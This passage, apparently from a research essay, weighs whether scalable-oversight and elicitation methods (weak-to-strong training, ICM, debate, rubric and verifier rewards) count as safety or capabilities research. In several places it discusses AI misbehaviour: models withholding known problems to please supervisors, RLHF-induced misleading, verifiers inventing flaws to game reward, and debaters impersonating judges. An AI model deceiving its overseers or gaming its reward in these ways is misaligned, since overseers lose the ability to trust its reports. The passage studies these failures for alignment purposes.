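The other problem is pretraining leakage, since the models' pretraining text probably included people discussing similar questions and often getting them right. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so a future model may hold that knowledge in a form that is harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. They used labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to train a student that reached 64.2%, against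 a ceiling of 74.9%. The student recovered about 42% of the performance gap (PGR), so generalization doesn't depend entirely on leakage.

Leakage matters much less to a company that wants to save money on labels today, because it wants human-level work from its models and they have already been trained on plenty of it.

### More skill from cheaper labels

Weak-to-strong generalization can easily be read as capabilities research. The paper's subtitle is *Eliciting Strong Capabilities with Weak Supervision*. Its metric, performance gap recovered (PGR), measures accuracy on a task, and a student model that finds better chess moves hasn't obviously become safer. A method with a high PGR lets a developer get a more skilled model from a weaker model's labels. PGR is also easy to compute automatically, which later made it a convenient target for AI agents doing research.

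Burns and colleagues count practical usefulness as an advantage of studying weak-to-strong generalization. They write that if GPT-4 could learn to follow instructions well without any human supervision, alignment would become "much simpler and cheaper today". They see such usefulness as a sign that the research is on the right track, but warn that alignment researchers often pursue it at the expense of the long-term problem.

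Even a perfect score on performance gap recovered (PGR) in these experiments would only match a model that ordinary training on correct labels can already produce. A perfect score could be an advance only on a task that nobody can label correctly.

### The same skill, put to the supervisor's purpose

Burns and colleagues describe the goal of alignment as "to steer already-capable models to do what we want them to do". On this view, the model already has the skill, and the weak labels only indicate what to use it for. For example, council officers who rate heat-pump reports might tend to underestimate the cost of work on old buildings. They still want accurate estimates, so an aligned model would learn to give those rather than the estimates the officers would have made.

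Burns and colleagues most want to elicit the abilities of a superhuman model that would help people oversee it, such as judging whether an action endangers anyone, whether a statement is true, and whether a program contains a hidden backdoor. People could then use a reward model with these abilities to train other systems. Eventually, Burns and colleagues want the first model capable of alignment research to be aligned well enough to help align its successors.

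This plan assumes that pretrained models have no long-term goals of their own, much as Hubinger and Kokotajlo's earlier discussion did. It also assumes either that the elicited judgments stay reliable when another model is trained to score well on them, or that little such training is needed. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train any model against them.

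The main weak-to-strong experiments don't distinguish between the two interpretations. The supervisor was always supposed to give the correct answer and made mistakes only because it lacked ability. A student that answered correctly where the supervisor erred was therefore both more capable than the supervisor and faithful to the supervisor's purpose.

### Separating skill from intent

One way to separate alignment from the elicitation of latent capability is to train a model on wrong labels for questions it can already answer. Researchers would first pick questions the model gets right when it has no reason to answer otherwise. They would then reward it for giving the supervisor's wrong answers to some of them and count how often it still answered the rest correctly. Greater skill couldn't raise this score much, because the model could already answer the questions.

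Burns and colleagues came close to this in an appendix. They kept the share of wrong labels fixed but changed which labels were wrong, in one case mislabeling the questions that the ceiling model was most confident of getting right. PGR varied widely between these versions, so the supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of what a student will learn.

Burns and colleagues call a model truthful if what it reports is true, and honest if it reports what it believes. On an honesty task, performance gap recovered (PGR) measures only truthfulness. A model that quotes an old electricity price because it doesn't know the new one loses as many points as a model that knows the new price and leaves it out to please its supervisors. Telling the two models apart requires separate evidence of what each believes, such as its answers to related questions when it has no reason to please its supervisors.

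A supervisor with a consistent bias is a harder test than one that makes random errors, because the student can learn the bias. For example, it can learn to favor the longer report if the supervisor always does. Random errors follow no pattern that the student could learn, so with enough examples it can recover the truth even if a fifth of the labels are wrong. In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues gave students labels with either random errors or errors they could reproduce exactly, keeping overall accuracy the same. Students became much more accurate than the labels with random errors, but hardly more accurate than the others. Human errors are often systematic, so a high PGR (performance gap recovered) with random errors would be weak evidence about alignment.

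*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels or train only on easier questions. In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a math problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. The character's opinion led several methods to wrong answers. In another, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Other tests mixed math problems with political value judgments that have no correct answer, where the model should have been less confident.

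No method did reliably well, and combining methods helped only somewhat. The models were fairly small, but the failures are informative because each method found a real pattern in the model's representations, though not the one the researchers were looking for.

### Doing without the supervisor

A developer can ignore the weak supervisor on questions where the strong model is more likely to be right. Lang and colleagues train the strong model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, which still requires a separate set of questions with known answers. When the predicted chance is above 80%, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. This raised PGR from 46% to 65% on the science questions and from 4% to 15% on the reading questions.

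Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor altogether. Jiaxin Wen had also led the 2024 experiments in which RLHF taught models to mislead people. The new method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label examples so that the labels fit together:

score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

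The search starts with random labels on about eight examples. At each step it picks another example, uses the model to find the most likely label given the existing ones, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked correct. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the change, though less often as the search goes on, so that it doesn't settle early on a poor set of labels. The model then trains on the finished labels.

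Labels that predict one another well probably follow a single rule, and correctness is an easy rule to find for a model trained on a lot of mathematics. ICM reached 77% accuracy in judging math solutions and 91% on a set of common misconceptions, compared with 78% and 92% for training on correct labels. In guessing which of two blog posts had a male author, ICM reached 80%, while people reached 60%.

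Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model that Anthropic uses in production scored the assistant about as high on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and programming. For a developer, ICM could replace an expensive part of post-training.

In the most revealing experiment, Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. The model could easily notice the word "sun" but had no information about what this person wanted. Even a few flawed labels from a supervisor could have supplied that information. ICM can therefore elicit skill without a supervisor, but it can't discover a supervisor's particular wishes. It works for alignment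 only where the model's own idea of "helpful" or "honest" matches people's, and Wen and colleagues say that people still have to check this, perhaps with scalable oversight.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates ICM, debate and a form of bootstrapping to a single procedure that searches for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. If that is right, some of debate's benefit also comes from what the model learned in pretraining.

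### Does reinforcement learning teach or elicit?

As Qu argues, whether training elicits a skill or adds one depends on what the model could already do. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning with automatic checks usually elicits skills or adds them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of *k* attempts succeeded, a measure known as pass@*k*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

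Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Given 128 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its success rate to 80% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 40%, but it can now solve only one of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the base models' rare successes to rule out lucky guesses. On the hardest grade-school problems, the base model answered 25 correctly and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good reasoning more frequent without adding any that the base model lacked. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions let a model solve problems it previously could not.

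In other experiments, models gained new abilities. Qu describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose models had learned two functions, *f* and *g*, but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught the models to calculate *f*(*g*(*x*)). In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and the models then solved problems whose solutions had a structure not seen in training. But *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on separate math skills greatly improved each skill without reliably helping models combine them.

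Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, attribute much of the conflict to task difficulty. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew what the models had seen. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. Reinforcement learning therefore added ability when the training tasks were just beyond what the model could do reliably.

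The conditions are still in dispute. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve longer chains of problems only if they had already seen some two-part chains. Models that had only the component skills didn't improve, which conflicts with Yuan's result. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a chess model's performance in pretraining was a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments used small models, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model exceed what its base model can do.

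### Why the dispute affects the label

Even if a better reward only elicits what is already in the model, that doesn't show that the method producing it is safety research. Researchers working on oversight could argue that they aren't adding capability, but the same argument would cover reinforcement learning on math and code, which companies use to make their products more capable and which few people would call safety research. Elicitation can also speed up AI development, as the dispute over RLHF showed.

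The case for counting oversight methods as capabilities research is stronger if rewards can add abilities just beyond a model's current reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing new training tasks as the model improves, so that each skill it learns brings the next within range. Answer keys make this possible for math problems, and a method that could reliably judge policy advice or research plans would make it possible for those tasks too.

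The same weak labels might elicit a skill that a large model already has but teach it to a smaller one, so using the distinction between eliciting and teaching to classify a method as safety or capabilities work would require considering the model too.

PGR can't show which case applies, because the ceiling model trains on many correct answers and may learn something new from them. Pass@*k* is also little help on Burns and colleagues' tasks. When a question has two possible answers, almost any model will hit the right one within a few attempts, and even a chess position usually has only a few dozen legal moves. Researchers would need tasks with long, open-ended answers, and would have to sample the base model many times before training it on weak labels.

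If the base model never writes a sound forecast of the council's heating costs in 10,000 attempts, but does so reliably after training on weak labels, then in practice it has learned something from the labels, perhaps by combining skills it already had. The council still wouldn't know whether the model would give its best forecast to officers who hoped for a lower figure.

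## 2022 to 2024: tests for telling safety research from capabilities research

From 2022, researchers proposed quick ways to decide what counts as safety research. Sampling a base model thousands of times can show whether a method taught it anything new, but a funder can't do that when reading a grant application. The proposed tests were based on a method's side effects on general ability, how closely safety benchmark scores correlate with general ability, which failure a project tries to fix, and what would have happened without the project. Whether a competitive oversight method counts as safety research depends on which test is used, and sometimes on which version of the test.

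### Side effects on general ability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, worried that people trying to make AI safer could bring dangerous AI closer. ("X-risk" means existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) They use "capabilities externality" to mean an increase in general ability that safety research causes as a side effect. General ability includes accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision-making. They don't consider such increases bad in themselves, since a smarter model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. But when a method raises both a safety score and general ability, it isn't clear whether it makes anyone safer overall.

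They recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves its safety score and how much it changes a measure of general ability, such as image recognition accuracy. The method improves the balance between safety and general ability if safety rises by more than it would have by default. More cautious researchers can also aim for almost no effect on general ability.

The trend among existing models provides a baseline for judging new methods. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those they trained on. Suppose two extra points of accuracy usually come with one extra point of anomaly detection. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection only moves the model along this trend, while a method that adds five points of detection and no accuracy moves it five points above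 the trend. Christiano's 2017 criterion of differential progress had no common unit for safety and capability. A trend line makes the two comparable by showing how much safety usually comes with a given gain in capability, at least where researchers can score both.

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, also treats the distinction between safety and capabilities research as a matter of degree. It predicts that researchers who have many ideas and readily drop them will have better ratios of safety to capabilities than those attached to one big idea, because they can choose among their ideas. This suggests that people who have worked on debate or amplification for years may have worse ratios.

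Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. For several of its 15 questions, researchers tick a box if the answer is unfavorable. They tick one box if the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study, another if it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, research and helpfulness, and a third if it improves safety by advancing other capabilities. A competitive oversight method would probably get all three ticks.

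But the sheet also has a box for approaches that trade off strongly against intelligence or economic usefulness, because companies are unlikely to adopt those unless regulations require it. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on altered images. It also makes them less accurate and much more expensive to train, so Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked competitive pressure but not general capabilities. A method leaves all these boxes empty only if it improves safety while barely affecting performance in either direction. They say that no single answer is decisive.

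### Correlation with general ability

Hendrycks and Mazeika were also among the researchers behind a larger study two years later. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. A developer could then train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They tested this in three steps:

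1. They ran 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, and rescaled each test so that the average score was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.
2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. This sum is a model's capabilities score. If there were only two tests and they tended to rise together, each would have a weight of about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41.
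3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. This measure, Spearman's correlation, is 100% when the order is the same and −100% when it is reversed.

The capabilities score alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. In the example below, the capabilities scores come from the study, but the two safety scores are invented.

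| Model | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattering the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 | 70 | 30 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1.10 | 58 | 55 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 | 61 | 45 |
| Gemma-1.1 2B Instruct | −4.07 | 40 | 40 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 | 35 | 60 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For truthfulness, only the second and third models change places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For flattery, the first and last change places, so Σd² is 32 and the correlation is −60%. A developer could probably raise the truthfulness score just by making the model more capable, but that would be more likely to lower the flattery score.

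The real benchmarks varied as widely:

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Quality of conversation, as judged by an AI model | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Questions chosen because they fooled older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
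| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards | Three sets of attacks | −28% to −43% |
| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Questions about long passages | QuALITY | 88.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The results for ANLI and jailbreaks stand out because both are supposed to measure robustness against attacks, and similar arguments support working on either. Ren and colleagues conclude that such arguments are a poor guide to what a benchmark measures.

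Calibration is an example of how a benchmark can mix safety with capability, and how to separate them. A common measure of calibration, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while another always says it is 99% sure and is right 90% of the time.

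Brier score = (stated probability − actual accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first model scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the second scores about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. The second looks better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Keeping only the first term of the formula reduced the correlation to 20.1%.

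The table includes GPQA and QuALITY because researchers use them in scalable oversight experiments. From the two benchmarks' high correlations, Ren and colleagues infer that many oversight methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". They also present an argument that oversight is "late-stage capabilities" work, since developers of very advanced systems will need better training signals than ordinary people can supply. Christiano's 2017 premises lead to a similar conclusion.

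The argument is stronger than the evidence from the correlations. Ren and colleagues measured how well models answer these questions on their own. In a debate experiment, researchers measure how much the debate helps a judge who can't see the passage or is weaker than the debaters. A larger model will answer more GPQA questions correctly, but this doesn't help a person who can't tell which of its answers are right. The high correlations therefore show that raw accuracy on these benchmarks is a poor measure of oversight, but they provide little evidence about the methods that researchers test on the benchmarks.

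### The failure a project addresses

Another test is which problem the research is meant to solve. A project counts as safety research if it repairs a specific alignment failure, such as a model hiding its doubts because judges prefer confident reports. Christiano applies a test of this kind when he demands that each RLHF project come with an argument about an important failure. A method can pass even if it also makes models more capable, so competitive methods aren't excluded from the start.

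In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are mainly properties of AI systems, and that sorting research by its effects on these properties works badly because important discoveries tend to be useful in many unexpected ways. For example, scalable oversight can catch misbehavior, but it will probably also help developers make high-quality training data once people can no longer label outputs correctly. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good because they expect different dangers. Those who think alignment is extremely difficult may consider most existing alignment research useless or harmful.

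Ngo suggests looking at two features of the work itself. One is whether it tries to prevent a model's worst behavior, which may be very rare, or to improve its average behavior. The other is whether it tries to understand how a model thinks, study its behavior from the outside, or just make something work. Ngo puts research on worst cases and on how models think at the alignment end of a spectrum, and scaling up models at the capabilities end. He puts scalable oversight in the exact center of his table, as the study of behavior in moderately bad cases. He calls the placements subjective, so the table is more useful for steering researchers toward one end than for settling disputes about work in the middle.

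### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual test is whether capabilities researchers would have done the same work anyway, and when. If companies would have developed a method a year later without the project, the project sped up the method's commercial use by at most about a year. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about this date for RLHF, even though they had several years of history to draw on. A new method has no such history, so anyone applying the test to it has to guess the date.

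If a method is useful to companies, they are more likely to have developed it anyway. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to work that advances both, includes scalable oversight and encourages people interested in capabilities to consider alignment topics. If many of them do, a safety researcher's own work adds less to capabilities, but also less to safety.

A method's effect also depends on what people build with it next. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* calls a technology dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. By that definition, a debate method could be beneficial if safety researchers are ready to use it to check dangerous plans, but harmful if the only people ready to use it are training more powerful agents.

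In their correlation study, Ren and colleagues also argue that if a safety property correlates closely with general capability, it will probably improve as models grow, even without safety research. Safety researchers should therefore work on problems that will persist. By this reasoning, flattering users deserves more attention than repeating common misconceptions.

### One reward model, different verdicts

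Suppose a company trains two models to write reports for the council. They start from the same base model, but their reward models differ. One reward model learned from council officers' unaided ratings, and the other from ratings the officers gave after reading a debate about each report. Researchers then test both writers on old heating projects whose costs are known, with these invented results:

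| | Unaided ratings | Ratings after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a correct cost estimate | 60% | 70% |
| Known problems that the report discloses | 40% | 65% |
| Average score on general ability tests | 80% | 81% |

A problem, such as an outdated electricity price, counts as known if the model identifies it when asked directly in a separate conversation. Debate has improved both honesty, which here means disclosing known problems in the report, and accuracy, which means getting the estimate right.

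The side-effect test gives different answers depending on how much capability gain a researcher will accept. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point on the general tests comes with two more points of disclosure. Debate's one-point gain on those tests would then predict a two-point rise in disclosure, but disclosure rose by 25 points, so debate has clearly improved the balance between safety and capabilities. A more cautious researcher who wants almost no capability gain would object to the ten-point rise in correct estimates, because the x-risk sheet lists research as a general capability.

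Under the correlation test, the company could pass or fail with the same reward model, depending on which result it presents as the main one. More capable models would probably make better cost estimates, so a benchmark of correct estimates would look like safetywashing. Disclosure might have little correlation with capability, or even a negative one, like the sycophancy benchmark.

The project passes the failure test for disclosure because the writer trained on unaided ratings was leaving out problems it could recognize. People would disagree about whether it passes for the cost estimates, because Leike and colleagues count an incorrect report as an alignment failure whatever the cause, while Christiano's definition makes an honest mistake a capability failure.

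Under the counterfactual test, if rivals would have developed something similar two years later because customers pay for correct estimates, the project brought both benefits forward by two years. But if the rivals' version would have improved only the estimates and left disclosure at 40%, the gain in honesty could last much longer. The project's lasting contribution would then be mostly to safety, though it would still have sped up the capability.

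| Test | Verdict on the debate-trained reward model | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects, compared with the trend | Safety | Counting report writing as a general ability |
| Side effects, with almost no capability gain allowed | Capabilities | Improving disclosure but not the estimates |
| Correlation | Capabilities if the benchmark is correct estimates, probably safety if it is disclosure | Finding that disclosure also follows capability |
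| Failure addressed | Safety for disclosure, disputed for the estimates | Finding that the writer didn't recognize the problems it left out |
| Counterfactual | Mostly safety if rivals would have improved only the estimates | Finding that rivals would soon have improved disclosure too |

Most of the disagreement comes from giving one label to a method that has two effects. The gain in disclosure scores fairly well on all the tests, and they differ mainly in the estimates they count as correct.

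### Correlation is not an effect

A correlation across existing models can't show what a method does to a particular model. Llama-3 70B differs from Llama-2 7B in size, data and training procedure, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. A method that trained a model to stop repeating myths it can already identify as false could raise its TruthfulQA score without teaching it anything new, even though the benchmark has an 81% correlation with capability. Conversely, a method could improve a score that has no such correlation and still make the model more capable. A more direct test is to train the same model with and without the method and compare the results.

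Ren and colleagues reply that researchers don't keep to such norms for long. Studies of how well image classifiers handle corrupted images once used scores that controlled for general ability, but later work gradually stopped using them. If a benchmark becomes popular and more capable models do better on it, researchers will face strong pressure to raise scores by making models more capable. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, like the calibration measure without its accuracy term.

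Their reply is a good reason not to use correlated benchmarks for public rankings, where developers compare different models and choose which results to advertise. But it doesn't weaken the case for using a controlled experiment to decide whether a particular method counts as safety research.

Correlations can also change. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models, although it now mostly tracks capability. Their figures come from openly available models released by early 2024, which are far weaker than today's.

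### A rule that excludes competitive methods

A competitive oversight method can pass a strict rule against capability gains if it performs only as well as existing methods. If another training method already produced correct estimates 70% of the time, the debate-trained writer would match its accuracy and be more honest. Its performance would look like a capability gain only when compared with unaided ratings. Researchers should therefore compare an oversight method with the best available alternative, not just with a weak baseline.

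The objection is correct for tasks that no other method can train a model to do. The strict rule would reject oversight methods for these tasks, where people most need them, because a researcher could pass only by leaving the model bad at the task.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that their main standard is the balance between safety and capabilities, and that avoiding all capability gains is only the more cautious option. To people who say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety, they reply that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require this, and that other researchers will supply the capabilities anyway. This answer works well for a project that needs a smarter model to experiment on, but less well for oversight, where the missing capability and the safety benefit can come from the same judgment. Safety researchers could wait for companies to build a better judge,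 but the companies might build one that improves cost estimates and ignores disclosure.

### Intent is easy to claim

Developers can describe almost any improvement to a model as fixing an alignment failure. A company could train its model to write better marketing copy and call this alignment because the model had misunderstood what users wanted. Ren and colleagues warn that people often treat work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers as safety research by default, and that researchers have an incentive to describe their work to grantmakers as safety research. Defining safety research by its motives makes this problem worse, because the same paper could count as safety research from one team and capabilities research from another.

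Asking about motives is a reasonable way to advise someone on what to study, since people usually know their own motives better than they can predict the effects of their work, but it is a poor way to label a finished method. A better version of the failure test would require researchers to name the failure in advance and show that it occurs without their method and becomes less common with it. In the example, the company would have to show that the first writer left out problems it recognized. A claim about marketing copy would be harder to support, unless the model had been writing worse copy than it was able to.

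### Sharper tests

A later review posted under Ngo's essay replaces the contrast between average and worst cases with one between fragile and robust methods. A fragile method works if developers can tolerate failures and fix each one as it appears, while a robust method has to work when even one failure would be too many. Fragile methods often suffice to advance capabilities, because a company can keep adjusting its product, but they are unlikely to suffice for alignment. Current debate training is still fragile by this standard. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques after seeing critics win with very long ones, and with a more dangerous system they might not get the chance to correct such a failure.

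Their 2026 experiment also shows the value of testing a method directly. They reported both the small gain in accuracy and the protection against a model that impersonates the judge, so readers learn much more about the method than they would from a single label. Canavan and colleagues' tests with misleading patterns serve a similar purpose.

The counterfactual test is also more precise when applied to a particular ability instead of a whole project. AI companies already work so hard on coding and mathematics that a small safety team is unlikely to speed up progress in them much. The team could have a larger effect on an ability that companies neglect. That is good if the ability is judging moral arguments, but it could be dangerous if the ability is finding flaws in the safeguards that control AI systems. Researchers would also have to check whether the training improves other abilities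 and whether companies could reuse the technique to improve them.

For the council's reports, researchers could examine the ten-point gain in correct estimates by sampling the base model many times on the same projects. Suppose the base model occasionally produced the correct estimate for seven of the ten points and never did for the other three. Debate would then have elicited an existing ability in most cases and apparently added a new one in the rest. The researchers could report 25 points of honesty, seven of elicitation and three of new capability, and let funders decide how much each is worth. They can do this only because the projects are old enough for the bills to have arrived. For a heating system not yet installed, they could still check whether the writer disclosed the doubts it expressed elsewhere, but not how accurate the estimate was.

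## 2025 and 2026: oversight-style rewards raise performance on hard-to-verify tasks

While researchers debated how to classify oversight methods, AI companies began using similar ideas in ordinary training to improve their models' performance. They wanted to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no automatic check. One example, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi service, is writing a research report. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, wrote that without this, AI can learn such tasks only by imitation or if its other skills happen to carry over, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

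Human graders can't replace the missing check. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of long olympiad proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. So developers used language models as judges and gave them some help.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

A rubric is a checklist written for one question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number in science. A strong model read a reference answer to each question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training, which had 7 billion parameters, then wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, judged which criteria each answer met:

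reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, over the first four hours. A formula gives a total of 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The table shows how two invented answers score under the published criteria and weights. One shows the calculation and advises caution, but then recommends all 780 units. The other correctly recommends 150 and explains why, but is very short.

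| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only part of the total | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows how the formula gives 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions severe acidosis and the need for caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |
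| Doesn't ignore the danger of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.0 / 5.3 = **0.38** | 2.6 / 5.3 = **0.49** |

The safe answer earns only a slightly higher reward. If the judge overlooks the second half of the fourth criterion and gives the full-dose answer credit for its calculation, that answer's reward rises to 0.51 and training favors the dangerous advice. Adding up points loses information even when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that answers that meet quite different criteria can earn the same reward, and propose a score that depends on how much each criterion reveals about quality.

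Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. They compared this with other ways of training the same model, using 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test that physicians wrote checklists for:

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings from a judge with no help | 23.9% |
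| Ratings from a judge who saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Ratings with an AI-written checklist, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Ratings with a checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| Ratings with an AI-written checklist based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Even without a reference answer, the checklist added eight points over an unaided judge. Some of that gain probably came from the knowledge of the stronger model that wrote the checklist. Basing the checklist on a reference answer added another four points.

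These scores may overstate the method's benefit, because HealthBench is itself a set of checklists and, in the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test. Multiple-choice science questions are a better check because their scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. On those questions, training with checklists beat training on unaided ratings by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

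Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether the judges could tell a medically approved answer from an altered one. Checklists made every judge more accurate, and the smallest judges improved most. Helping a weak judge in this way is the aim of scalable oversight, although the researchers wanted a better training signal.

### Kimi K2 grades its own answers

Moonshot dispensed with the separate judge. As the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) explains, the K2 model grades its own answers to open-ended requests:

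1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 studies examples of better and worse answers, so that it starts out as a competent critic.
2. It writes several answers to a request.
3. As the critic, it compares the answers in pairs and ranks them. It uses general rubrics such as clarity, rules against known tricks, and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of request.
4. It also attempts tasks with checkable answers, and the results keep updating the critic.

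Moonshot hopes that a critic that learns to recognize good work on easy-to-check tasks, such as mathematics and code, will also become a better judge of hard-to-check work, such as essays and advice.

The evidence that self-grading worked is indirect. On Moonshot's own collection of open-ended requests in Chinese, K2 beat a version of ChatGPT 65% of the time and lost 17% of the time. But the two models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of self-grading. A direct test would be to train K2 twice, once with this reward and once without it.

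The rules against tricks forbid K2 from opening with praise for the user or explaining why its answer is good. They also discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that K2 may therefore overstate its certainty. A heat-pump report written under these rules would read well, but the rules would discourage the model from mentioning uncertainty about the electricity price.

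### A verifier for the verifier

The Chinese company DeepSeek put more effort into training the judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work for this, since many proofs have no final number and a model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning. The researchers used no formal proof checker, so people or other models had to judge the proofs.

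Mathematicians graded a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 (rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier model then learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, experts rated the verifier's reviews, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those ratings to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the grade. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the reviews, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

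The model that writes the proofs also has to review and grade its own work:

reward = 0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of its own grade × quality of its review

The verifier grades the proof. If the proof is worthless and the model calls it perfect, the model earns nothing, because its own grade is as wrong as possible. If the model correctly reports the flaws, it earns 0.24. A model that writes a correct proof and recognizes it as correct earns the full 1.

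Shao and colleagues added this reward for honesty to make the model better at mathematics. Without such training, a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. A model that can identify its own mistakes can keep revising the proof until it finds none.

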